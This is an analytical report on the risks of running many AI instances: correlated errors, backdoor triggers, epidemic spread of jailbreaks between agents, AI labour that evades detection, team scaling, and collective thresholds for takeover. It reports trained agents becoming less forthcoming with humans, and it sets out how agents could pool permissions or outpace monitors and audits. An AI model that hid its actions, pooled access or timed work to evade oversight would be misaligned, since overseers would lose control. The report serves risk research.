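### What different prompts and contexts change

Instances in real use have different contexts, but varying the prompt seems to make their errors of judgement only a little more independent. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single model's outputs remained similar even when researchers changed the prompts or the amount of randomness in the output.

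When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two conventions, three copies were still worth between 1.08 and 1.51 independent observers, depending on the model. Giving half the copies in each team the swapped version removed a shared habit of answering "A" when there was no evidence, but the teams still did worse than teams with independent errors. Letting Opus 5.5 reason at maximum effort multiplied its output by 13 but left the effective number of independent observers at 1.10. Combining four different Claude models helped more. All three observers were wrong at once 7.5% of the time, against 9% for copies of Opus 5.5, although the mixed team was less accurate on average.

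Correlated errors limit how much information more copies can add. In the model of *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), m copies that read the same evidence and whose errors have a correlation of ρ provide as much information as m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent readers. This approaches 1/ρ as m grows. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies provide slightly less information than two independent readers, and adding more copies cannot raise the total above two. Varying the prompts can lower ρ, but it cannot remove errors that come from the model itself.

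The context can also determine when a flaw that leads to harmful action shows. If a model misbehaved only in a rare kind of task, its instances would fail at different times as they came across such tasks, and operators who noticed the first failure could stop the other instances.

The trigger could also be something that all the instances encounter at once, such as a date, a news story or an update to their instructions. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw, but the trigger is an event that has a 1% chance of happening on a given day and makes all 1,000 instances fail. The expected number of failures that day is still 0.1, but there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that any instance fails, in which case they all do. It would also take a long time to rule this flaw out by observing good behaviour. After three months without a failure, its probability would have fallen only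 from 1% to about 0.4%, because the trigger might not have occurred yet. Hidden triggers are possible in principle. Dung and Mai describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which standard safety training failed to remove one that the researchers had planted.

People also make correlated mistakes, and studying them can separate the effects of shared training from those of shared information. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed forecasts by 6,608 people. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Being on the same team may not have caused this, since the forecasters may not have joined teams at random. Communication between AI agents could add to the correlation they already have from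 their shared weights.

### When one instance affects another

Failures can spread between instances if one instance's output becomes another's input. An instance might pass on a harmful instruction or persuade others to join a plan that no user asked for. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the reproduction number, R0, which here is the average number of instances to which one affected instance passes the failure when no others are yet affected.

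If R0 is below 1, every chain of transmission eventually ends. A chain that starts with one instance reaches 1/(1 − R0) instances on average, including the first. At an R0 of 0.9, that average is ten, whether thousands or millions of instances are running. If R0 is above 1, the chain can grow until it runs short of unaffected instances.

The share it finally reaches, z, follows from a short argument. Suppose N instances meet at random and zN of them become affected. Each passes the behaviour on R0 times on average, so there are R0·z·N transmissions in all, or R0·z for each instance. The chance that a particular instance escapes all of them is exp(−R0·z). That must equal the share that remains unaffected, 1 − z, which gives

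z = 1 − exp(−R0·z).

When R0 is 1 or less, the only solution is a share of zero, so any spread dies out. The share is 18% at an R0 of 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. A small change in R0 near 1 therefore makes a large difference to the share.

An outbreak can also die out by luck while only a few instances are affected. Under the same assumptions, the chance that one starting instance sets off a large outbreak is also z, so at an R0 of 1.5 it fails to do so 42% of the time. The equation also assumes that each instance becomes affected at most once. Real agents often work in teams and seldom contact others at random, so an outbreak might end without spreading beyond one team.

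R0 depends on how many contacts each affected agent has and how likely each contact is to pass on the behaviour. If an affected agent sends messages to ten others, and each has a 15% chance of taking up the behaviour, R0 is 1.5 in a population of any size. An operator could bring it below 1 by limiting each agent to six messages, without shutting down any instances.

The number of instances affects R0 if it changes how many contacts each one has. Suppose all the agents read one message board, and each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking up what an affected agent posts. R0 is then 0.5 with 500 agents and 2 with 2,000, so an outbreak that would die out among 500 agents would reach most of a group of 2,000. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face communicated through a board of this kind.

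If R0 is above 1, spread makes the expected number of affected instances grow faster than N, even when R0 stays fixed. More instances mean more chances for an outbreak to start, and each outbreak has more instances to reach. Suppose each instance has a one-in-a-million chance per day of starting a chain, and R0 is 1.5. The expected number affected is then about 0.34 a day with 1,000 instances and about 34 a day with 10,000. This is a hundredfold increase, whereas failures that didn't spread would increase only tenfold.

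Instances can contact each other without running at the same time, as the GitHub messages in the AISI tests showed. Memory files and shared documents could also carry a behaviour from one instance to a later one. A cap on how many instances run at once would do little to stop this kind of spread, because later instances can still read the text.

### Simulations and experiments on spread

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Agent Smith*, which simulated up to a million agents based on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images. In each round the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair showed the other an image from its memory and asked about it. The researchers altered one image so that agents holding it tended to pass it on and to produce harmful text. They put it into a single agent's memory, and it spread exponentially through the population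 without further intervention.

In their mathematical model, an affected agent asks the question in about half of its conversations, so R0 is half the chance that it then passes the image on, divided by the chance that it recovers in a given round. The image dies out if the chance of passing it on is no more than twice the chance of recovery. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents. With more agents the spread takes longer, but going from a thousand to a million only about doubles the number of rounds.

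This experiment also shows how shared weights help an attack spread. The researchers designed the image for one model, and it worked on agent after agent because they were all copies of that model. In a population of different models, the image would probably have failed more often, lowering R0. Models and safeguards have changed a great deal since then, so the simulation is better evidence for the mechanism than for how vulnerable today's agents are.

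Some behaviours spread only when enough agents already follow them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* by repeatedly pairing language-model agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list, and both earned a reward if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the groups settled on a common name without central direction.

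The researchers then added agents that always used a name different from the established one. When these committed agents exceeded a critical share of the group, they converted all the others. That share ranged from a few per cent to about two-thirds, depending on the model and on which name the group had already adopted. Choosing a name is harmless, and the agents had a direct incentive to agree, so an agent with a strong reason to refuse might be much harder to convert.

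The number of committed agents needed to reach a critical share grows with N. If the share is 10%, it takes 100 committed agents to convert a population of 1,000 and 100,000 to convert a million. Independent failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 will almost never produce that many, however large the population, but a shared flaw could produce all of them on the same day.

Spread can also increase N by creating new instances. In 2026, researchers from Toronto and Cambridge presented an AI program that spreads by itself.

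### A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

Unwanted behaviour can also spread from one generation of AI systems to the next. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has modelled what happens as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The model divides this work into cooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that support human oversight, and uncooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that undermine it.

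Uncooperative labour starts at 5% of the total and grows in two ways. Cooperative work produces some by accident, at a rate of about 6%, a process EleutherAI calls leakage. Existing uncooperative labour also reproduces itself. Developers and cooperative systems detect and fix some of the misbehaviour, while uncooperative systems work on evading detection. In the central run, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. When EleutherAI ran the model many times with random values for the uncertain parameters, the uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of runs. EleutherAI classifies runs above that level as high-risk.

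In the central run, the uncooperative share of labour would shrink if leakage didn't keep replenishing it, like a disease that would disappear without new cases from outside. At the start, developers have fixed about 28% of the uncooperative labour, so each unit reproduces only about 0.72 units that escape correction, roughly equivalent to an R0 below 1. With self-reproduction switched off, leakage produces a share of at most about 5%, so most of the eventual 25% comes from the combination of leakage and self-reproduction.

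The central run converges to the same uncooperative share whatever share it starts with. Halving the leakage brings that final share below 10%, as does roughly tripling the monitoring or fixing known problems about six times as fast. Developers can only fix problems they have observed, so even extremely fast fixing, on its own, leaves a share of about 8%.

These results have little bearing on the number of instances, because the model is based on shares of labour. If both kinds of labour doubled and nothing else changed, the shares would stay the same. But in the model, monitoring can become harder as automation grows, so expanding AI labour still matters if oversight doesn't keep up.

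The 25% also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, which EleutherAI calls a crude assumption. It says this is not true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%. EleutherAI therefore wants researchers to estimate reproduction numbers for uncooperative behaviour through every known channel, including poisoned training data and systems that copy themselves. It doubts that any single experiment could settle these numbers, because they depend on the environment and on the best strategy that uncooperative systems discover.

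## How much more many agents can do than one

So far, this report has treated each additional instance as one more place where something can go wrong. Each instance is also another worker, and a misaligned model could use many of them to do things that a single agent could not. They may make more separate attempts at the same task, finish a job sooner by dividing it up, or share discoveries to reach a result that a lone agent never would.

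These gains are easy to confuse in experiments. If 100 agents find a better answer in an hour than one agent does, the reason may be teamwork, or it may be that the best of 100 tries usually beats a single try. To measure the effect of teamwork, researchers have to compare the team with the best result from 100 agents working separately. To find out whether the team is only faster, they also have to give the single agent more time.

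### The returns exponent and Amdahl's law

If N agents working together produce N^λ times as much as one agent in the same time, λ is the returns exponent. Economists use it to describe human research teams and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is 1, the agents lose nothing by working together. 100 agents produce 10 times as much as one if λ is 0.5, and about 25 times as much if λ is 0.7.

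The same numbers apply to speed. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 days. With a λ of 0.5, 100 agents finish it in 10 days, using 1,000 agent-days. With a λ of 0.7, they finish in 4 days, using about 400. Opportunities for separate failures grow in proportion to agent-days, so the team has four to ten times as many as the lone agent.

Amdahl's law describes a different limit, which depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. If that share is s and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, the job goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as it would with one worker. The speed-up never exceeds 1/s, however many workers there are. If 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, the job can go at most 20 times as fast.

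The table compares the two rules, as an illustration.

| Agents | Output with λ = 0.5 | Output with λ = 0.7 | Speed-up by Amdahl's law, 5% in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 630 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 15,800 | 20 |

Up to 100 agents, the values in the three columns are close enough that a noisy experiment might not distinguish them. At a million agents, the highest value is almost 800 times the lowest. Most controlled experiments on team size have used between two and 100 agents, so they provide very little evidence about teams of a million.

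The parts of a job often depend on one another, which limits how well agents can divide it. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) models a team in which each agent improves its own part of a shared solution while the other parts stay fixed. A coordinator then checks the changes and merges those that don't interfere with each other. It can merge every improvement at once if no parts interact, but if every part affects every other, it can safely merge only one change per round unless it also checks combinations of changes. The team gets stuck if progress requires two changes at once, for example when two software modules share an interface and each agent can edit only one of them.

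Ilin and Richtárik tested this with agents that planned routes for robots on a shared floor. A team of six finished its search about twice as fast as a single agent that controlled all the robots. That speedup corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. Under Amdahl's law, it would mean that 40% of the work was done in sequence.

### More separate attempts

Separate attempts help even if the agents never communicate. If one agent solves a task one time in 1,000, at least one of 100 agents solves it about 10% of the time. This calculation uses the independence formula again, with success in place of failure.

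As the number of agents grows, the best score rises much more slowly than the chance of success. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is then μ + σ·a_N, where a_N is roughly √(2 ln N). The exact value of a_N is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Going from 10 agents to 100 therefore raises the expected best score by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 200 adds about a quarter of one.

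Their measurements show a similar flattening. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, about 100 times on each of 12 long tasks, which included writing fast code for graphics chips, proving theorems and exploiting a browser vulnerability, and scored every attempt automatically. Running 20 agents gave 60% to 94% of the improvement from running 100. The normal model often predicted too high a score for the best of 100 agents, partly because scores on some tasks clustered just below a ceiling.

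As the number of agents grows, risk can rise much faster than the expected best score. Under the normal model, an attempt beats the mean by three standard deviations about once in 740 tries. At least one of 10 agents does so 1.3% of the time, and at least one of 100 does so 13% of the time. Going from 10 agents to 100 therefore raises the chance of reaching that threshold almost tenfold, while the expected best score rises by only one standard deviation. If a harmful act depends on reaching a fixed threshold, such as the skill needed to get into a particular computer, the chance of reaching it matters more than the expected best score.

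Both calculations assume independent attempts. If all copies of a model have the same blind spot, another thousand attempts won't get past it.

### Finishing sooner

For the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 agents. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, most of the improvement came with the increase from one agent to 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the main benefit of using more than 10 agents was speed.

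Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation, in which one instance acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. The instances all run on the same weights and communicate through a message board. They all get the same reward, which depends on what the organisation achieves before a deadline.

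With eight hires, the trained model scored 39.0% on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% when it worked alone. The organisation beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. It did not help on the coding benchmarks. When Zarov and colleagues let the single agent produce as many tokens as the whole organisation, it recovered about four-fifths of the gain. The organisation still reached similar scores in about a third of the calculated time. If we count all nine agents, a threefold speed-up corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

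Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Understanding AI reports. He considers this in line with economists' estimates for human teams. By his estimate, a swarm of 100 agents does the work of 10 to 25.

This range may not hold for later models, because teamwork is partly a skill that models learn in training. Noam Brown of OpenAI has explained that earlier reasoning models learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and rewards them for reaching objectives together. Zarov and colleagues found that the way of organising agents that helped their trained model lowered the scores of two other models, each on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

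Teams can also be slower than one agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on rebuilding 200 programs from a working copy and its documentation, without the source code. In each team, a lead agent divided the task among workers. The teams built better programs than a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. In the slowest arrangements, the lead waited for its workers before continuing. The teams also did far more checking than the single agent, so this comparison doesn't show how long each would take to reach the same quality.

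The value of extra workers depended on their job. A strong lead with two cheap workers to investigate and plan scored 3.2% higher than a strong agent alone, and one with sixteen scored 7.1% higher. Adding workers to write or test the code stopped helping beyond four. Samway and colleagues explain that each planner could explore a different part of the unknown program and report something new, while more programmers split the code into more pieces for the lead to join. They ran each fixed team size only once, so small differences may be noise.

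### Results that a lone agent does not reach

Extra time doesn't always let a single agent catch up with a team. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) compared teams with separate agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games whose rules the player has to discover without instructions. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have far surpassed at these games, because a model that already solved most of them would have left little room for a team to improve.

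The agents in a team were identical and had no leader. They wrote their findings to a shared log, tried different approaches and adopted another agent's approach only if it had clearly done better. Park and colleagues ran 64 trials of a single agent on each of 25 games, and 20 trials for each team size. Teams of three solved 4.6% of the games on average, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. It took 13 separate agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five.

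A single agent solved fewer than 1% of the games, so the five-agent team succeeded more than eight times as often. If success counts as output, λ was above 1. As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose a task has four steps and an agent has a one in four chance of completing each. A lone agent completes all four about 0.4% of the time, and at least one of five separate agents does so 1.9% of the time. If the five share every success, each step needs only one agent to complete it, and the team finishes the task 34% of the time. It would take about 105 separate agents to match that rate.

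The same calculation predicts a plateau. With 20 agents that share every success, the chance of completing the task is almost 99%, so the next thousand agents add almost nothing. Returns can therefore be above 1 while a team is small and close to zero once it is large. Park and colleagues note that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

The most striking result came from a game called LP85, which five-agent teams solved in 65% of trials and a single agent never solved in 64 trials. Those 64 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 4.6%, but even at that rate, at least one of five agents working separately would succeed only 21% of the time. Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as the whole team had. It completed no level of LP85 in more than 10% of trials, while the team still completed the fifth level in 90%.

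The overall result depends on a small number of games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at least once, and on seven games they made slightly less progress than separate agents. Teams also needed enough moves to explore. With one-fifth of the usual moves per agent, the team never got past the first level of LP85 and did worse than a single agent with the same total number of moves.

Teams also did well on two tasks closer to real research. One was to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams filled 94.5% of the space on average, against 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents, which used the same total agent-hours. According to the best team's log, one agent proposed placing pieces where they touched the most neighbours, but its program was slow. Another agent rebuilt the idea from the written description and made it fast enough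 to use, and a third extended it to the sides of the rectangle.

The other task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents that communicated had written a 1,957-byte program. The best program from four agents working separately was 3,160 bytes, and the smallest known program by a human was 2,461 bytes.

Each of these tasks has a score that agents can use to check whether an idea has improved the result. On a set of computer tasks where agents often couldn't rank partial solutions, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite, also found that coordination could make results much better or much worse, depending on the task.

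### When a team gets too large

Wang and colleagues tested much larger teams than Park and colleagues did. Their agents also had no leader, and they shared findings on a forum. On one task that required a program to classify the points of a network, a team of two that worked for six hours scored 57.4 on average. The better of two separate agents scored 57.6, so sharing added nothing and the whole gain over a single agent came from the second attempt.

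That result is for one task. Across eight tasks and team sizes from two to nine, the average team beat the best of an equal number of separate agents in 48 of 65 comparisons. On the same network task, a team of ten scored 79.0, against 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents. On a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, eight of the ten teams beat the best result from 100 separate agents.

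Wang and colleagues tried teams of 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four the average score was lower than with teams of 64. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

One likely reason is that agents copy each other. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but it can also lead a large team to settle on one approach too early. Splitting the agents into ten separate teams allows them to settle on ten different approaches. Teams' average lead over separate agents still grew with the total number of agents, from 10% with 10 agents to 27% with 100.

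The decline between 64 and 100 agents is less certain than the other results, because Wang and colleagues ran those sizes only once or twice per task and the forum's index no longer listed every post for such large teams. A better way of organising the messages might move the peak. But on the three tasks where they compared the two arrangements, teams with a manager agent that assigned the work scored lower than separate agents, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

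Teams also helped a stronger model less. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams of ten beat separate agents on three of eight tasks, tied on three and did worse on two. On the tasks that were easy for this model, a few separate attempts already came close to the highest score.

### Naam against the models of self-improving AI

The size of λ is central to a dispute about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. If millions of copies of a model could do AI research together, their discoveries might produce better models, which would make further discoveries. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has modelled this loop. The futurist Ramez Naam argues that Forethought and others expect far too much from adding researchers.

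According to Naam, an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which means a λ of 1. He also describes a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in which, at a given level of software, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which means a λ of about 1.4. Replacing one researcher with 100 multiplies output by 100 under the first assumption, by about 570 under the second, and by 10 to 25 under Ord's range.

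Naam thinks the returns on hard problems are lower still. He accepts that many agents can finish work faster, but he finds that their ability to solve harder problems often stops improving after a modest number. He reads the clearest evidence on larger teams as pointing to logarithmic growth or weaker. Under logarithmic growth, if going from 10 agents to 100 adds five points to a score, the next five points take 1,000 agents and the five after that take 10,000. Naam concludes that such returns could not sustain a loop of self-improvement if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

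The results from large teams support him. Wang and colleagues ran teams of 100 and cite an earlier system that grew past a thousand agents. That system's performance followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off. Results from small teams fit less well. Park and colleagues found returns above 1 on the hardest games, and in both papers teamwork helped most where lone agents rarely succeeded.

The two sides also measure different things. Naam mostly relies on test scores, which have a ceiling. Samway and colleagues' lead agent with sixteen planners scored 7.1% higher than a single agent, which would give a λ of about 0.02 if the score measured output. In figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, as a single agent and 93.3% with several. The score rose by 6%, but the share of wrong answers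 fell by 44%. The importance of that gain depends on how much the remaining questions matter.

The models of self-improvement have the opposite problem, because more research activity doesn't always mean more progress. According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only about 60%. Token use doesn't measure the number of agents, and a shortage of chips for experiments could have caused some of the gap. But the figures are a reason not to treat the amount of AI work as a measure of discoveries.

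Much of the disagreement is about how research is structured. If it consists mainly of steps whose success agents can check, like the levels of a game, sharing helps and λ could be high, at least for moderate numbers of agents. If it depends on rare new ideas that every copy of a model is equally unlikely to have, more copies add little. Brown doubts that swarms will soon speed up AI research a hundredfold, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

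### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The largest example so far comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Zarov and colleagues note that around 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced the final proof. Naam says the run lasted 88 hours.

If all 10,000 worked throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. But one agent working alone might have needed much less time. With a λ of 0.5, the swarm would have worked only 100 times as fast as one agent, so one agent would have needed about a year. With a λ of 0.7, it would have needed a little over six years. Both figures assume that one agent could have found the proof at all.

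Nobody knows how many agents the proof needed. Understanding AI reports that Brown has no evidence that it took 10,000. He thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI never ran that comparison because it would have been so expensive. With a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, 1,000 agents would have taken 12 to 18 days instead of less than four. Brown gives most of the credit to the new model and less than 10% to the use of many agents.

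Without a smaller run for comparison, the result can't be used to estimate λ. If the proof holds up, it shows that 10,000 agents can work towards one difficult result for days without communication problems ruining the effort, but not whether fewer agents could have achieved it.

### From benchmarks to harmful tasks

One of the 12 tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiments is close to a harmful task. Agents tried to exploit a browser vulnerability that has since been patched, and they earned up to 16 points for reaching a series of milestones.

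| Qwen3.8-27B agents | Average or expected best score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| One agent | 3.75 |
| Best of ten separate agents | 4.98 |
| One team of ten | 5.40 |
| Best of 100 separate agents | 6.00 |
| Best of ten teams of ten | 7.00 |

A hundred agents in teams got almost twice as far as one agent, but still less than halfway to the full 16 points. Agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached all 16 with enough attempts, and they did at least as well working separately as in teams. On this task, using a better model helped more than using a hundred times as many agents. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests of single agents may still understate what several teams can do.

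Teams did best when they had clear feedback, and breaking into a computer provides it. Other routes to a catastrophe provide much less. An attempt to gain lasting influence over a government, for example, might show no measurable result for months, so agents could not easily tell which of their approaches was working. The gains that teams showed on game and coding benchmarks are therefore a better guide to cyberattacks than to politics.

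A failed attempt also has almost no consequences in a benchmark, but in the real world it may alert someone. Whether a larger team is then more or less likely to succeed depends on how the defenders work. For example, a job of 100 agent-days takes one agent 100 days, while 100 agents with a λ of 0.5 finish it in 10 days but use 1,000 agent-days. If defenders monitor every agent and each agent-day carries a 0.1% chance of discovery, they catch the lone agent 10% of the time and the team 63% of the time, because the team uses ten times as many agent-days. If they instead rely on occasional audits, with a 1% chance of one on any given day, the two percentages are reversed, because the team finishes in a tenth of the time.

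Amdahl's law probably limits many harmful plans more tightly than it limits writing code. Extra agents can't shorten the time a plan spends waiting for a delivery, a laboratory result or a person's reply. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time one agent would need for the whole plan, even a million agents can't finish it more than ten times as fast.

Benchmarks also measure how well agents cooperate on tasks that people give them. To use the same skills against people's wishes, the agents would have to agree on a harmful aim, or at least not refuse to help. When Zarov and colleagues tested their trained agents in invented scenarios, none took control from humans or joined a cyberattack. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, the agents became less likely to tell humans what was happening as training progressed. The researchers suspect this happened because the training never rewarded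 reporting, but they haven't tested this.

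## Outcomes that need many instances

Some harms may need a minimum number of cooperating instances, called the collective threshold, N*. Reaching this number makes the harm possible but not certain, because the instances still have to share the aim, coordinate and get past anyone who tries to stop them.

Nobody has observed a catastrophe that requires a minimum number of instances, so the argument for such a threshold relies on describing how it could arise. A group of instances could finish a large job before anyone intervenes. It could combine access that operators had given to separate instances. Or AI systems could come to do so much of the world's work that people can no longer manage without them.

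### Finishing before anyone intervenes

Let W be the amount of work an outcome requires, measured in the days one agent would need for it, and let T be the number of days before people notice and step in. With a returns exponent of λ, N agents do T × N^λ days' worth of single-agent work in T days. They finish in time if this is at least W. Solving for N gives

N* = (W/T)^(1/λ).

For example, if a job would take one agent 1,000 days and defenders need 10 days to respond, a group of agents has to work 100 times as fast as one agent to finish in that time.

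| Returns exponent λ | Threshold N* | Agent-days used in 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | about 720 | about 7,200 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Ord's estimates for recent swarms cover the range from 0.5 to 0.7, so the same job could take several hundred agents or ten thousand.

Low returns also make the threshold more sensitive to how fast people respond. If defenders need 5 days instead of 10, N* doubles when λ is 1 but quadruples, from 10,000 to 40,000, when λ is 0.5. With λ still at 0.5 and a 10-day response, a new model that does the job in half the time cuts N* from 10,000 to 2,500. The threshold depends on the model and the defenders as well as on the harm, so a number of instances that was too small with one model may be large enough with its successor.

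The formula assumes that agents can divide the whole job. If 0.5% of this job has to happen in sequence, that part takes 5 of the 10 days. Even if the agents divide the rest perfectly, they need 199 agents instead of 100. If 1% has to happen in sequence, that part takes all 10 days, and no number of agents is enough.

Another assumption is that the group stays the same size. With λ at 0.5, a fixed group needs 10,000 agents to finish in 10 days, but a group that doubled every day could start with 125. It would have 128,000 by the end. The starting number of agents is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a group that can obtain more hardware.

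### Combining access

Operators often give an agent only the permissions it needs for its task, so that no single agent can do much damage. This protection weakens if agents can pool their permissions. In a toy example, an outcome requires ten different permissions, and each instance holds one of them, assigned at random. Ten instances have a 0.04% chance of holding all ten permissions between them. The chance rises to 21% with 20 instances, 63% with 30, and 95% with 50.

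This threshold is steep and depends on how operators distribute access. Neither λ nor T affects it, because the instances only have to exchange what they hold. If one of the ten permissions goes to only 1 in 1,000 instances, a group needs about 700 members for an even chance of including an instance that has it, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. No group is large enough if that permission goes to no instance at all, and the threshold falls to one if every instance has all ten.

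The AISI tests provide small-scale evidence that agents share access, since later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. RAND, a US non-profit research institution, has published the much broader claim that AI models and agents collectively achieve capabilities no single model possesses and already amount to a distributed superintelligence. But different people run these millions of systems for different purposes. Together the systems can have every ability a harmful plan requires even if no group of them can combine those abilities.

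### AI labour compared with human labour

The third kind of threshold is a ratio between AI and human labour. If each instance does the work of w people and H people work alongside them, AI does half of the total work once the number of instances, N, reaches H/w. If each instance does the work of two people, that takes 2,500 instances in a company with 5,000 employees and 15 million in a country with 30 million workers.

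As the ratio rises, less human attention is available for each instance, and switching the AI off becomes more disruptive. Nothing special has to happen at the halfway point. A thousand reviewers who each work eight hours a day can spend eight hours a day on each of 1,000 instances, but only about 29 seconds on each of a million. A company whose agents do 5% of its work can stop using them with little disruption, but one whose agents do 95% may not survive without them. A threshold appears if the disruption becomes so great that people will no longer accept it, even when they have good evidence that something is wrong.

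Human workers can also refuse to carry out an order, which limits what anyone in charge of them can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that whoever controls all the AIs in the future will not need humans. If the AI systems themselves are misaligned, everyone would lose the leverage that comes from being needed.

Researchers disagree about how soon AI labour could reach this scale. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. This disagreement matters less for the other two mechanisms, which might need only thousands of instances. Kokotajlo and Erdil also discuss how AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumber,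 and whether the mostly good behaviour of current systems is relevant evidence. Being outnumbered by AI systems is dangerous only if they want something incompatible with what people want.

### How uncertainty turns a step into a slope

If someone knew W, T and λ exactly, the risk from the first mechanism would be zero below N* and would jump at N*. But no one could estimate the work needed for an unprecedented event that precisely. The next illustration keeps T at 10 days and λ at 0.5 but treats W as uncertain. The median of W is still 1,000 days of single-agent work, and its logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so W has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 100 and 10,000 days.

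A hundred agents do 100 days' worth of work in the time available. This is one standard deviation below the median amount needed, so the chance that it is enough is 16%. Ten times as many agents do only about three times as much work, which moves the total up by half a standard deviation.

| Instances | Enough if W is exactly 1,000? | Chance that they are enough if W is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 16% |
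| 1,000 | No | 31% |
| 10,000 | Yes, just | 50% |
| 100,000 | Yes | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | Yes | 84% |

To get a probability of catastrophe, these percentages must be multiplied by the chance that the model attempts the harm and the chance that nothing else stops it. Going from 100 instances to 100,000 raises the percentage only about fourfold, and doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it from 50% to 56%. So a harm that has a threshold can seem to depend only weakly on the number of instances when the threshold is unknown.

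The more precisely W is known, the more steeply the risk rises with the number of instances. If the standard deviation is 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two), the chance is 0.04% at 100 instances, 5% at 1,000, 50% at 10,000 and 95% at 100,000. The risk then grows about a hundredfold between 100 and 1,000 instances.

The risk from repeated attempts also depends on why W is uncertain. If W is fixed but unknown, ten attempts by 100 agents have the same 16% chance of success as one, because a job that is too big for them once is too big every time. But W could vary because defences are weaker on some days than on others. If each of ten attempts meets an independent value of W, the chance that 100 agents are enough at least once is 82%. A long period without harm is therefore weak evidence that a group of 100 is too small, unless the group had many good opportunities and tried to use them.

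### The argument that numbers could be enough

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower people without being smarter than them. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The training computation would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Hardware that could repeat that computation within a year could instead run about 300 million copies for that year.

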